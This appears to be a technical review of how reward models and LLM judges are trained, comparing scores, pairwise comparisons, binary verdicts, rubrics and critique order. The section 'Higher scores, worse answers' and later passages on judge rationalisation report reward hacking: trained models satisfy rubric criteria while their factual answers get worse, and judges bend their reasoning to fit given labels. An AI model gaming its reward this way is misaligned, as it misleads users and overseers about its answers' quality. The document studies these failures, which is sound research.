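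These errors add up over a solution. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so one rejected step fails it. If Qwen-PRM-7B's errors were independent, a ten-step solution with no mistakes would pass 62% of the time, and one with a single wrong step would pass 45%. The verdict on the whole solution is much less informative than a reader might expect from the 95.4% figure.

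False positives also limit best-of-N sampling. Suppose 10% of a model's solutions are correct, and a verifier accepts all of these and 5% of the wrong ones. A solution picked at random from those it accepts is correct 69% of the time, and generating more solutions doesn't raise that percentage. Agrawal and colleagues prove this limit and say that false negatives, by contrast, only slow the search. But that is true of false negatives only if the verifier never accepts a wrong solution. In this example, rejecting half of the correct solutions would lower the limit from 69% to 53%. The researchers' method for reducing false positives includes training on pairs of correct and incorrect steps, and it reduced Qwen-PRM-7B's false-positive rate from 69.3% to 47.1%.

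Step labels are now used beyond mathematics. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a process reward model for writing software tests that expose bugs. The model reached 77.1% accuracy, 80.8% precision and 78.6% recall. These figures imply that about 57% of the test steps were correct, so the model's accuracy was 20 percentage points higher than it would have been if it had always answered "correct".

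### Adding up a checklist

"Is this a good medical answer?" is too vague for a reliable yes or no. A rubric can divide it into narrower questions, and a weighted sum turns the verdicts back into a score:

score = Σ w(k) × v(k) / Σ w(k)

Here v(k) is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and w(k) is the criterion's weight. Ten equally weighted criteria give eleven possible scores, so a checklist keeps some of the detail that a single verdict loses.

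Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such checklists in reinforcement learning. A language model wrote an average of about 7.5 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. For a question about a patient with severe acidosis, one essential criterion required the response to recommend about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and those about avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, and Qwen2.5-7B learned from the results.

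In the best version, the judge read the whole checklist and gave one score from 1 to 10, rather than adding up verdicts. Models trained this way scored 35.9% on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Models scored 23.9% when the training judge had no checklist and 31.7% when it saw only a reference answer. This is good evidence that a checklist helps a judge, but weaker evidence for adding up binary labels. GPT-4o-mini also graded the trained models, so part of the gain may reflect its preferences.

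Rubrics can also be combined with correctness checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a project that used verifiable rewards for questions with fixed answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, and got better results than with either alone.

### Weights that don't mean what they seem to

The weights in a checklist are often little more than guesses. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. But equal weights can let minor criteria outweigh a factual error. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response that names the wrong capital of France but beats a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

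One solution is to have a language model compare the criteria two at a time and calculate weights from its choices. Suppose the model rates a correct capital as more important than a heading or a closing, and rates those two equally. If the more important criterion in a pair always counts three times as much, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and a response with only the correct capital beats one with only the heading and closing by 0.6 to 0.4. If it counts twice as much, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the responses tie. The method did better than equal weights on six preference benchmarks, but the developer still has to choose the ratio.

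Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either, because many systems add up a judge's confidence in each criterion instead of the judge's yes-or-no verdicts. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure how much higher a criterion's average score is when responses meet it than when they don't. If that difference is 20 for one criterion and 4 for another, the first has five times the influence.

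Removing these differences made the results worse. Using the judge's raw confidence scores, Fan and colleagues correctly ranked every response in 75.3% of groups on one dataset. Rescaling every criterion to the same gap lowered this to 70.3%, partly because it magnified the noise in criteria with small gaps. Converting the scores to yes or no before adding them lowered it to 31.4%, largely because of ties. Developers can therefore train on binary labels and still use the probabilities when they add up a checklist.

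### Higher scores, worse answers

A model trained on a checklist may learn to satisfy it without giving better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found two causes: mistakes by the judge and gaps in the rubric.

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger judges on 82.9% of medical criteria. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, it increasingly gave the model being trained credit for criteria that model hadn't met. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

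The stronger judge didn't solve the second problem. The panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something.

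*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes part of the problem to adding up the verdicts, because meeting easy criteria can make up for failing a crucial one. After training on medical checklists, Qwen3-4B's score on detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria from doctors, such as whether the response clearly tells the user to seek emergency care, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long, but shortening them by 42% didn't help.

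Grouping the same criteria, and counting a group only if the response met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the loss. The full method also rewrites each group and adds a condition that makes the group fail, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score. The damage also depends on the subject, since judges without a rubric preferred the trained models in writing and dialogue.

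*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if a response fails an essential criterion. This stops minor points from compensating for a serious failure, but if every response to a prompt fails, they all get the same reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) adds up the scores for a random selection of the criteria, so that the model can't rely on the same easy ones every time.

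### Training a model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

A developer can train a classifier on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to predict which responses users will like. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method from 2024, trains the chat model directly, without a separate evaluator. It makes approved responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to a fixed copy of the original model. KTO doesn't need two responses to the same prompt, so it can use clicks that DPO can't. But it produces a chat model, so a developer who wants to filter data or monitor another system still has to train an evaluator.

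## Experiments that compare the formats on matched data

Published results rarely show whether pairwise comparisons, scores or binary verdicts work best for training an evaluator, because evaluators trained on different formats have usually also learned from different prompts, responses and annotators. These other differences can matter far more than the format. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) gives an example from reward models built on Llama 3 70B. On the hardest chat questions in RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%, models trained on HH-RLHF (comparisons), Open Assistant (scores) or HelpSteer (scores) reached at most 60% accuracy. Training on HelpSteer2, a more carefully labelled set of scores, raised accuracy above 80%. The format can't explain the gap of more than 20 points between HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, because both contain scores.

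Converting scores into comparisons keeps the prompts and responses the same but puts comparisons at a disadvantage, because two responses that both score 3 produce no comparison, even though an annotator might well have preferred one of them. A fair test needs people to both score and compare the same responses. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, collected both kinds of label and ran what they describe as the first head-to-head comparison of the formats on matched data.

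### Two questions about the same responses

Annotators read a prompt with two responses and scored each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Then they compared the two by choosing one of seven options. They could rate either response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, or mark neither as valid. They couldn't declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences. The guidelines defined each level of preference. For example, a response was "much better" if it was the only correct one.

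Three to five annotators supplied by Scale AI judged each pair. Their raw answers agreed only moderately, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and the weighting penalises large disagreements most. To clean the data, Wang and colleagues coded the answers from −3 to 3, kept the three closest answers for each pair, and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For example, a pair with answers of −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be dropped, because the three closest answers, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. This removed 10% of the pairs and raised agreement to 0.843. Removing another 22%, whose average answer rounded to zero, raised it to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs.

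Much of that rise is automatic, since discarding the answers that disagree must increase agreement among the rest. The 0.878 figure shows that the remaining labels are clean, but 0.489 is a better guide to how much people agree when they compare two responses.

The comparisons mostly matched the scores, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, which suggests that comparisons capture differences too small for a five-point scale. Some of these preferences may instead reflect the guidelines, which told annotators to choose the shorter response if two seemed otherwise tied. The same annotators also scored the responses first, which may have influenced their comparisons. Bansal and colleagues, who had different workers give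 the scores and the comparisons, found much more disagreement between the formats.

### A near tie on RewardBench

Wang and colleagues trained every model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and tested it on RewardBench. For scores, they used a squared-error loss. For comparisons, they used either the plain Bradley-Terry loss or one of the versions that account for preference strength.

| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
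|---|---|
| Scores for all five attributes | 92.4% |
| Scores for helpfulness only | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, Bradley-Terry weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness scores, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1% |
| Joint comparison, verdict only | 90.0% |
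| Joint comparison, written justification and verdict | 88.1% |

The best model trained on scores and the best one trained from scratch on comparisons differ by 0.3 points, too little to show which is better. RewardBench has 2,985 test pairs, so the sampling error on an accuracy of 93% is about half a point. The researchers also saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score, so each result partly reflects luck. When they later removed 42 prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench and retrained the 93.7% model, it scored 93.3%, a bigger change than the 0.3 points between the formats.

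Other choices mattered more than the format. Plain Bradley-Terry, which discards the strength of preference, did 1.2 points worse than the weighted version on the same pairs. The model that scored 93.7% dropped to 92.7% when its training data included the pairs on which annotators widely disagreed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. But the margin version also uses the strength of preference and gained nothing, so how the loss uses it matters too.

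The match between the two datasets isn't exact. HelpSteer2 has scores for about 10,000 prompts, while the cleaning left comparisons for only about 7,000. Training used two passes over the scores but only one over the comparisons, because a second pass made the Bradley-Terry models overfit. Comparisons therefore performed about as well as scores with fewer examples, although those examples were the clearest ones.

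### Why training on both helped

Training on scores and then on comparisons gave 93.7% accuracy, better than either alone. When Wang and colleagues instead used comparisons calculated from the scores in the second stage, accuracy was 92.9%, no better than after the first stage, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. People's direct comparisons must therefore have contained information that the scores lacked, such as preferences between responses with equal scores.

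The order of the stages also matters. Starting with comparisons and finishing with scores gave only 92.2%. A Bradley-Terry model's outputs can run from about −35 to 5, while the helpfulness labels run from 0 to 4, so the second stage starts with very large errors. Starting with scores avoids this because the Bradley-Terry loss works with outputs in any range.

The researchers gained the last 0.4 points by extrapolation, extending the change in the model's weights between the first and second stages further in the same direction. They tried more than two dozen distances, so 94.1% probably slightly overstates the method's performance. It was still the top score among more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024, before RewardBench saturated.

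The difference between direct comparisons and comparisons calculated from scores was much larger when they were used to train a chat model with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, the model scored 38.1 before training, 40.4 after training on direct comparisons and 32.6 after training on calculated ones. On the harder Arena-Hard benchmark, it scored 55.7 before training, and both kinds of comparison lowered the score, direct ones to 52.8 and calculated ones to 47.7. A developer who plans to use comparisons has good reason to collect them directly, even if scores already exist.

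### Written justifications made joint comparison worse

The annotators also explained each choice in writing, and Wang and colleagues used these explanations to train a judge that reads both responses, writes a justification and names the winner. This judge reached 88.1%, while a judge trained only to name the winner reached 90.0%. Both did worse than every reward model that scored responses separately.

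The justifications may have been the problem. Annotators had little guidance on how to write them, and the text averaged only about 100 words. Learning to imitate such text takes up much of the training and doesn't necessarily improve the judge's decisions. The researchers warn that 6,600 free-form examples can't settle whether explanations help, and that more structured explanations might help.

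Nvidia's judge was trained only to name the better response, without data on how strongly it was preferred, so it should be compared with plain Bradley-Terry, at 91.5%, rather than the weighted version. That comparison also makes the gap between joint comparison and separate scoring smaller. Meta found the opposite order with its chat characters, as a joint model was slightly more accurate than a separate scorer. But Meta's joint model output a number and was trained with a loss designed for comparisons, whereas Nvidia's judge was trained to predict words.

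### Matching the evaluator to the job

Similar accuracy doesn't make the evaluators interchangeable. Wang and colleagues rate each kind for three uses:

| Evaluator | Filtering training data | RLHF | Helping a person decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on scores | Best | Suitable | Suitable |
| Trained with Bradley-Terry | Suitable | Best | Unsuitable |
| Joint comparison with justification | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Best |

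The ratings for filtering reflect whether one threshold can work for every prompt. The model trained on scores mostly outputs values between 0 and 4, where 3 means "mostly helpful". The best Bradley-Terry model gave RewardBench responses rewards between −33.5 and 2.65, and a response with a reward of −15 was as likely to be preferred in its pair as rejected. The Bradley-Terry model can therefore filter only by picking the best response to each prompt.

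The "best" rating for RLHF has weaker support. It is based on the accuracy of the model trained on both kinds of label, and the researchers didn't run reinforcement learning with an otherwise identical reward model trained only on the HelpSteer2 scores. The judge with justifications is slower than the other two because it may write hundreds of tokens per decision, while they need about as much computation as generating a single token.

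### What subtraction removes

The Nvidia experiment compares labels that people gave in answer to different questions. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study a narrower choice, which arises when a developer already has numerical scores for several responses to each prompt. The developer can train the reward model to learn the scores themselves or the differences between scores for the same prompt. Both methods use the same labels, so any difference in the results comes from the loss.

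Their theory splits each score, y, into a part the model can learn, a disturbance that depends only on the prompt, and random error:

y = f(prompt, response) + b(prompt) + error

The disturbance b might come from a topic that annotators mark strictly, or from a question so easy that every answer gets a high score. It is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from another:

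y(1) − y(2) = f(1) + b − f(2) − b + errors = f(1) − f(2) + errors

The loss for learning differences compares the model's score gap with the annotators' score gap:

loss = ((r(1) − r(2)) − (y(1) − y(2)))²

To see what can go wrong without subtraction, suppose each correct detail in a response is worth one point, but annotators score responses to a question about boiling points two points too high and responses to a question about contract law two points too low.

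| Prompt | Correct details | Disturbance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling point | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Boiling point | 2 | +2 | 4 |
| Contract law | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Contract law | 4 | −2 | 2 |

A model that can only count details and fit a straight line to the four scores learns:

score = 4 − 0.6 × details

The model that learns scores directly has learned that details make a response worse, and it ranks the responses in both pairs in the wrong order. Learning from score differences gives the right order, because one extra detail adds one point in each pair. More data of the same kind wouldn't help the model that learns scores directly. The disturbance adds a term to Lee and colleagues' bound on that model's error, and the term doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

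The model in this example fails because it can't tell the prompts apart. A reward model built on a language model takes the prompt as input, so it can learn that answers about contract law tend to get low scores. Subtraction then has less to remove.

### What subtraction costs

Subtraction also discards information. Suppose the annotators now mark both questions fairly, so the scores in the example should be 1, 2, 3 and 4, but each contains a random error of typically half a point. Fitting a line through all four scores estimates the value of a detail with a typical error of 0.22 points, compared with 0.50 points when using only the differences. The differences are less precise because each one contains the errors of two scores and compares responses only one detail apart, while the line also compares responses with one detail to responses with four.

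Which method is better therefore depends on how far annotators' scores are off on each question. In this example, learning from differences becomes more accurate once annotators are more than about 0.56 points too generous on one question and too strict on the other. If both responses to each prompt had the same number of details, the differences would contain no information about the value of a detail, and it could be learned only from the direct scores.

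Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models. Neither method is better in every case. Subtraction always removes the bias from the disturbance, but it can increase the variance, which is how much the result depends on random errors in the labels. The increase is large when responses to the same prompt rarely differ in the ways that matter.

They tested this in a simulation with 200 prompts and eight sampled responses per prompt. The possible responses fell into two groups, and which group was better depended on the prompt. The researchers varied how often the sample included the less common group and the size of the disturbance. They measured *regret*, the true reward lost by choosing the response the model ranked highest instead of the best one. The table gives the regret from learning scores minus the regret from learning differences, so a positive number means that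 learning differences lost less reward.

| Share of responses from the rarer group | No disturbance | Disturbance of 0.25 | Disturbance of 0.5 | Disturbance of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.833 | −0.815 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.004 | +0.001 | +0.019 | +0.249 |
| 20% | −0.0002 | +0.002 | +0.009 | +0.125 |
| 50% | −0.0001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.005 |

The sign changes as the theory predicts, but learning scores carries a far larger risk than learning differences. When at least 2% of responses came from the rarer group, learning differences did worse by at most 0.004, while learning scores could do worse by 0.249. Scores had a large advantage only when the data contained no comparison between the groups. In this simulation, differences are the safer choice unless the responses to each prompt are nearly all alike.

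The result was less simple on real text. Lee and colleagues had Llama 3.2 3B write 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with three existing reward models. They then trained simple linear scorers on 800 of the prompts. With 64 or more labelled responses per prompt, learning differences gave lower regret for all three sources of scores. With 512, regret was 9.7% to 24.0% lower. Few developers have that many responses per prompt. Nvidia's annotators judged two, and OpenAI's ranked four to nine for InstructGPT, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary human datasets.

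The proofs cover numerical scores and squared error, but not the Bradley-Terry loss, which Lee and colleagues leave to future work. A disturbance that depends only on the prompt cancels in that loss too, however. One of their experiments used a Bradley-Terry style loss to guide a search for solutions to 100 competition maths problems. With one type of scorer, the search solved 16 problems using this loss and 15 without it. With another type, it solved 13 and 10. Each result comes from a single search run, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

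### Reasoning steps, where pairs did better

The clearest matched result in favour of pairs comes from process reward models. Agrawal and colleagues cut the false-positive rate of Qwen-PRM-7B from 69.3% to 47.1% with a training method called PRISM, which changes several things at once. In a separate test, they changed only the loss, training the same model on the same correct and incorrect steps, once with a yes-or-no loss for each step and once with a Bradley-Terry loss for each pair.

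| Training | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Before further training | 69.3% |
| Yes-or-no loss | 67.3% |
| Pairwise loss | 61.8% |

The pairwise loss therefore accounts for a difference of 5.5 points. Most of the 22-point drop came from the rest of the method, which adds harder wrong steps and trains on the easiest pairs first. To make these steps, Agrawal and colleagues take a later step from the same solution and present it too early, so it looks relevant but doesn't follow from what comes before. These examples were not enough without the pairwise loss, since the false-positive rate was still 67.0% with about 132,000 examples and a yes-or-no loss.

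The paper explains the pairwise loss's advantage with an example in which the model scores a correct step 0.85 and a subtly wrong one 0.80. The order is already right, and the pairwise loss only widens the gap, whereas the yes-or-no loss pushes the wrong step's score hard towards zero. This can damage what the model has learned about the valid reasoning the two steps share.

But a false-positive rate depends on a threshold, and the pairwise loss doesn't set one. If training lowered every score by the same amount, fewer steps would pass, whether wrong or correct. The share of correct steps the model rejected did rise in a similar run with the pairwise loss, from 4.3% to 7.1%, and it rose to 12.7% with the full method. The full method gave a better trade-off than the original model across a range of thresholds, but the test that changed only the loss doesn't include this check. Part of the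 5.5 points could therefore come from a stricter threshold rather than better judgement.

Results on a second benchmark, ProcessBench, are also a reason for caution. The benchmark tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. With the full method, F1 rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on grade-school problems but fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on olympiad problems.

### Images, where scores did better

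Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*. They trained one reward model on scores from 1 to 5 and another on pairs with a Bradley-Terry loss. Both started from the same kind of vision-language model, scored one image at a time, and learned from images made by the same pool of generators. The team then used each to train Qwen's image generator. They report that the reward model trained on scores led to better images, with finer texture and fewer artefacts, and they adopted scores for all their reward models of this kind.

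The only evidence for this is example images for three prompts, with no measurements and no count of how often people preferred one set to the other. The finished generator improved from 55.23 to 57.84 on the team's own benchmark, but that gain came from the whole training process, so it can't be attributed to the choice of labels alone.

The annotators also followed different instructions. Those who gave scores rated visual quality and freedom from distortions. Those who compared images had to consider the match with the prompt first, then distortions, then texture, and general appeal last. If only one image missed part of the prompt, they had to choose the other, even if it looked worse. Xu and colleagues say that good generators usually satisfy the first two criteria, so most comparisons depended on appearance. Even so, a reward model that learned only to judge appearance has an advantage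 when the test measures appearance.

The team's explanation is that a score records how good an image is, while a comparison records only which of two images is better. This can't be the whole reason, because the generator learned through a version of GRPO, which rewards an image only for being better than the others in its group. If scores did help, they must have done so by helping the reward model rank images for the same prompt.

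### Which conflicts the theory explains

In Lee and colleagues' theory, scores might produce a better order because when strong generators make two images for the same prompt, both are usually good, so comparing them gives little information and a lot of noise. Scores also let the model learn by contrasting good images for one prompt with bad images for another.

The same theory fits the result on reasoning steps, though only by analogy, because the theory covers numerical scores and these labels are yes-or-no verdicts. The two steps in a pair follow the same problem and the same earlier reasoning, so anything that makes a model rate all continuations higher, such as a fluent solution so far, cancels in the comparison. The correct and incorrect steps also differ in the very quality being judged, so subtraction does little harm.

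Together these accounts would explain why pairs worked better in one study and scores in the other. But they were proposed after the results were known, and neither team measured how large the disturbance was or how much the responses to each prompt differed. The different instructions explain the image study's result at least as well.

The near tie in Nvidia's experiment is easier to explain. Several people scored each response, which averages out some of the differences in strictness, and a 70-billion-parameter model can learn much of what remains from the prompt. The theory can't explain why training on both kinds of label worked better than training on either alone. In Lee and colleagues' setting, the comparisons are derived from the scores, so they can't add information, whereas Nvidia's annotators recorded preferences that their scores had missed.

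A developer who already has scores for several responses per prompt can test the two losses directly. In the simulation, Lee and colleagues set aside a fifth of the prompts at a time, trained on the rest with different mixtures of the two losses, and kept the mixture that best predicted score differences on the held-out prompts. The chosen mixture performed nearly as well as the better of the two losses wherever the data contained both groups of responses. The method failed when one group was missing, because the error didn't show up in any of the score differences used for the test.

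## Turning conversations into judgement data

A judge writes its verdict as text, so its training records must contain the instructions it will follow and the text it should write, as well as responses and labels. Andrei calls the conversations between users and models that these records quote "object-level".

### The same label in two records

A reward model takes the user's question and a response as input. The label is stored separately, either in its own field or in the name of the field that holds the response. A judge takes a new prompt that quotes the question and the response, describes the task, includes any rubric and specifies the format of the judge's answer. The label becomes part of the text that the judge is trained to write.

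Here are three labels from the boiling-point example, where A gives 93 °C with an explanation, C gives only 93 °C, and B gives 100 °C:

| Label | Reward model's record | Judge's input | Judge's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | The question, with A in the "chosen" field and C in the "rejected" field | "Which response is better, 1 or 2?", then the question, C as response 1 and A as response 2 | "Both temperatures are right, but only response 2 explains why. Verdict: 2" |
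| C scores 4 | The question, C and the number 4 | "Score this response from 1 to 5", then the rubric, the question and C | "The temperature is right, but there is no explanation. Score: 4" |
| B is incorrect | The question, B and the value "false" | "Is the temperature correct?", then the question and B | "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level, not at 2,000 metres. Verdict: No" |

Because the judge's input includes the task, one dataset can contain labels for the same response on different criteria. C should get a "yes" on its temperature and a "no" on whether it explains why. For a reward model with a single output, those labels would contradict each other, because both records contain the same question and response.

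In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a judge and a reward model from Qwen2-7B on the same human preferences. The judge, Con-J, reads an instruction, a question and two answers, then writes a rationale and its choice. It was right on 72.4% of creative-writing pairs, against 69.4% for the reward model, which scored each answer separately. On maths and code, the two were within a percentage point. A reward model that read both answers together did no better than the separate scorer, so reading the answers together doesn't alone explain Con-J's advantage in creative writing.

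### From 16 datasets to 577,000 records

Few datasets include the reasons behind their labels, because explaining a judgement takes an annotator much longer than making it. Developers therefore often have a language model write critiques explaining the labels. Atla did this for Selene Mini, a judge built from Llama 3.1 8B and released in January 2025. Its 577,000 training records came from 16 public datasets, which together covered pairwise comparisons, scores and binary verdicts.

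*Atla Selene Mini* describes how Atla first put each example into a judge's prompt. For comparisons, it placed the two responses in random order, so position gave no clue to the winner. It then paired each correct verdict with a wrong one. For a comparison or a yes-or-no question, the wrong verdict was the opposite. For a score from 1 to 5, Atla picked a random score at least two points away, so if the correct score was 4, the wrong one would be 1 or 2. If annotators had called a tie, the wrong verdict named either response as the winner. Finally, a language model wrote a critique arguing for each verdict.

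The two-point gap keeps defensible scores from being used as wrong verdicts, since a reasonable annotator might give C a 3. But it also means no pair of judgements contrasts a 4 with a 3, and a judge needs to make that kind of distinction between responses of similar quality.

In one of Atla's examples, a user asks for a funny author's note for a comic mystery novel, and the response is a flat paragraph with no jokes. The rubric measures how well the response uses humour. The correct judgement is a score of 1, with the explanation that the response has no humour. The wrong judgement is a score of 3, with praise for the response's humour and a suggestion to add more wit.

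About 70% of the pairs contained critiques and verdicts, and the other 30% contained only verdicts. This mixture follows an earlier judge, SFR-Judge. The verdict-only pairs probably help because all of their loss comes from the verdict.

The critique didn't support its verdict in 23.7% of the wrong judgements and 0.8% of the correct ones. A model that has to defend "100 °C" as correct may end up explaining why that answer is wrong. Atla used a prompted language model to find the mismatches, but removed them only from the correct judgements. If a sound critique stays attached to a wrong verdict, training can make the sound critique less likely too. The finished judge still had mismatches in only about 0.1% of 3,000 test evaluations.

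Atla trained on wrong judgements as well as correct ones because imitating correct ones had worked poorly. *Selecting a training objective for an AI evaluator* (Andrei, 2024) reports that imitation made both correct and incorrect judgements more likely. Ye and colleagues suggest this happens because a judge can imitate the wording of correct judgements without learning when each one applies. For example, "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" is correct for some prompts, and the same sentence with the answers swapped is correct for others. Training on contrasting judgements raised Con-J's accuracy on maths from 63.4% to 85.0%, while imitating only the correct ones raised it to 64.2%. However, Con-J had generated those judgements itself before training, so it had less to learn from imitating them than from imitating a stronger model's.

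Atla trained Selene Mini by combining DPO, which makes the correct judgement more likely relative to the wrong one, with an ordinary language-model loss on the correct judgement. Compared with the original Llama model, Selene Mini improved most at scoring, where its average correlation with reference scores rose from 0.47 to 0.65. Its average accuracy rose from about 69% to 78% on comparisons, and from about 83% to 85% on classification.

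### Two meanings of "chosen" and "rejected"

Preference data and judgement data can both have fields called "chosen" and "rejected". In preference data, these fields hold two responses to a user, while in Selene Mini's judgement data they hold two judgements of the same material.

| Data | Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data | The user's question | A, which gives 93 °C and explains why | B, which gives 100 °C |
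| Judgement data | Instructions, the question and B | "That is the sea-level figure. Verdict: No" | "The figure is well known. Verdict: Yes" |

B is a bad response, so it is the rejected half of the preference record. In the judgement record, B is part of the prompt, and the chosen half is a correct criticism of B. Atla's 23.7% therefore refers to flawed judgements, not flawed responses.

A developer can mix up the two kinds of file without noticing, because the field names match and training software may accept either. DPO on the preference record teaches a model to answer questions more like A, while DPO on the judgement record teaches it to recognise that B is wrong. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on judgement records would score judgements, when the developer probably wanted it to score responses.

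### Should the critique come first?

Selene Mini writes its critique before its verdict. In a literature review for Atla, Andrei recommends this order, arguing that it generally produces better-calibrated scores, whereas a judge that scores first goes on to rationalise its score. Andrei gives no data for this, but the mechanism is plausible. A language model produces each word from the text before it, so a verdict can depend on a critique only if the critique comes first. This also means that a mistaken critique can lead to a wrong verdict.

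Putting the critique first in the record doesn't fully prevent rationalisation, because the model that wrote Atla's critiques was given the verdict it had to justify. A developer can instead have a model judge the material without seeing the label, then keep an attempt whose verdict matches the label. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Through the Judge's Eyes* with human ratings of stories, essays, summaries, translations and chatbot responses. They collected 16 attempts per example and kept the reasoning from the first one that matched the human rating.

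Training on both this reasoning and the rating raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's average rank correlation with people from 0.197 to 0.281. Training on the ratings alone gave 0.191. But the judge started as a reasoning model, so training on bare ratings may have suppressed the reasoning it relied on. In Nvidia's experiment with human justifications, described earlier, the judge instead did better when trained only on the verdict.

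*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also supports putting the reasoning before the verdict. Most models judged less consistently when they had to give a verdict with no explanation. Like the training experiment, though, this compares an explanation with no explanation, so it doesn't test whether the explanation should come before or after the verdict.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested whether a judge should write its critique or its verdict first. They prompted two judges to decide whether responses met the criteria in a rubric, and used the verdicts as rewards to train two small chat models. The judges wrote the critique first, the verdict first, or only the verdict. Writing the verdict first gave the best result, or tied for it, in 12 of 16 combinations of judge, chat model and test set.

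The advantage came mostly from the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, for which verdict-first was best or tied for best in all eight combinations. For GPT-OSS-20B, verdict-first was best or tied in four of the eight, and most differences were small. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's inaccurate critiques lead it to wrong verdicts. GPT-OSS-20B can also reason before it answers, in which case "verdict first" describes only the order of the visible text.

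They also found that, in seven of eight settings, critiques matched verdicts more often when the verdict came first. This is weak evidence for that order, because a match doesn't show that the reasoning in the critique led to the verdict. A judge that rationalises would also write critiques that match its verdicts. The same problem affects an older result from *Are Training Resources Insufficient?* (2021), in which explanations written after a prediction were better clues to the predicted label than those written before it.

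Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested for rationalisation more directly. They showed judges two summaries and changed only the labels, for example by swapping which one was marked as LLM-written. The judges' choices and explanations shifted towards the labels. The best remedy had the judge write notes citing the source text, locked them, and then let it score the summaries only from those notes. This went further than putting reasoning first, because the judge could no longer change its evidence to suit a preference.

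Critiques may also make an evaluator less reliant on shortcuts in its training data. Ye and colleagues deliberately biased their training data, for instance by making the correct maths answers wordier than the wrong ones. Con-J did about equally well with and without critiques on normal test questions. When the test set reversed the bias, the version with critiques did clearly better, provided that more than about a third of the training data had been biased. Developers who suspect that their labels contain such shortcuts therefore have a reason to include critiques, even if doing so doesn't raise the benchmark score.

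None of these experiments trained a judge on the same critiques in both orders, so the best order for training records is unsettled. Putting the critique first is a reasonable default for a capable judge, but a developer with a small judge should test both orders.

The software that extracts verdicts has to match the order the records use. Some developers save computation by reading only the probabilities of a judge's first word. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 judges didn't start with a verdict on 12–49% of pairs. In such cases, across all the judges they tested, verdicts forced from the first word flipped 89.7% of the time when the responses swapped places. Letting the judge finish reduced this to 47.5%. Judges that did start with a verdict reasoned their way to the other one on up to 5.5% of pairs.

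### Storing only the correct verdict

With reinforcement learning, the record doesn't need a critique. It contains the judge's prompt and the correct verdict, and the judge generates its own reasoning during training. If the correct verdict is "A over C", the judge is rewarded for each attempt that ends by choosing A.

*JudgeLRM* (2025) prompts the judge to put its detailed reasoning in one marked section and its final answer in another. The judge scores two responses from 1 to 10, and a program can read the scores from the answer section to calculate the reward. Nobody has to write a critique for a wrong verdict, so the mismatches that Atla found in its generated data don't arise in the stored records.

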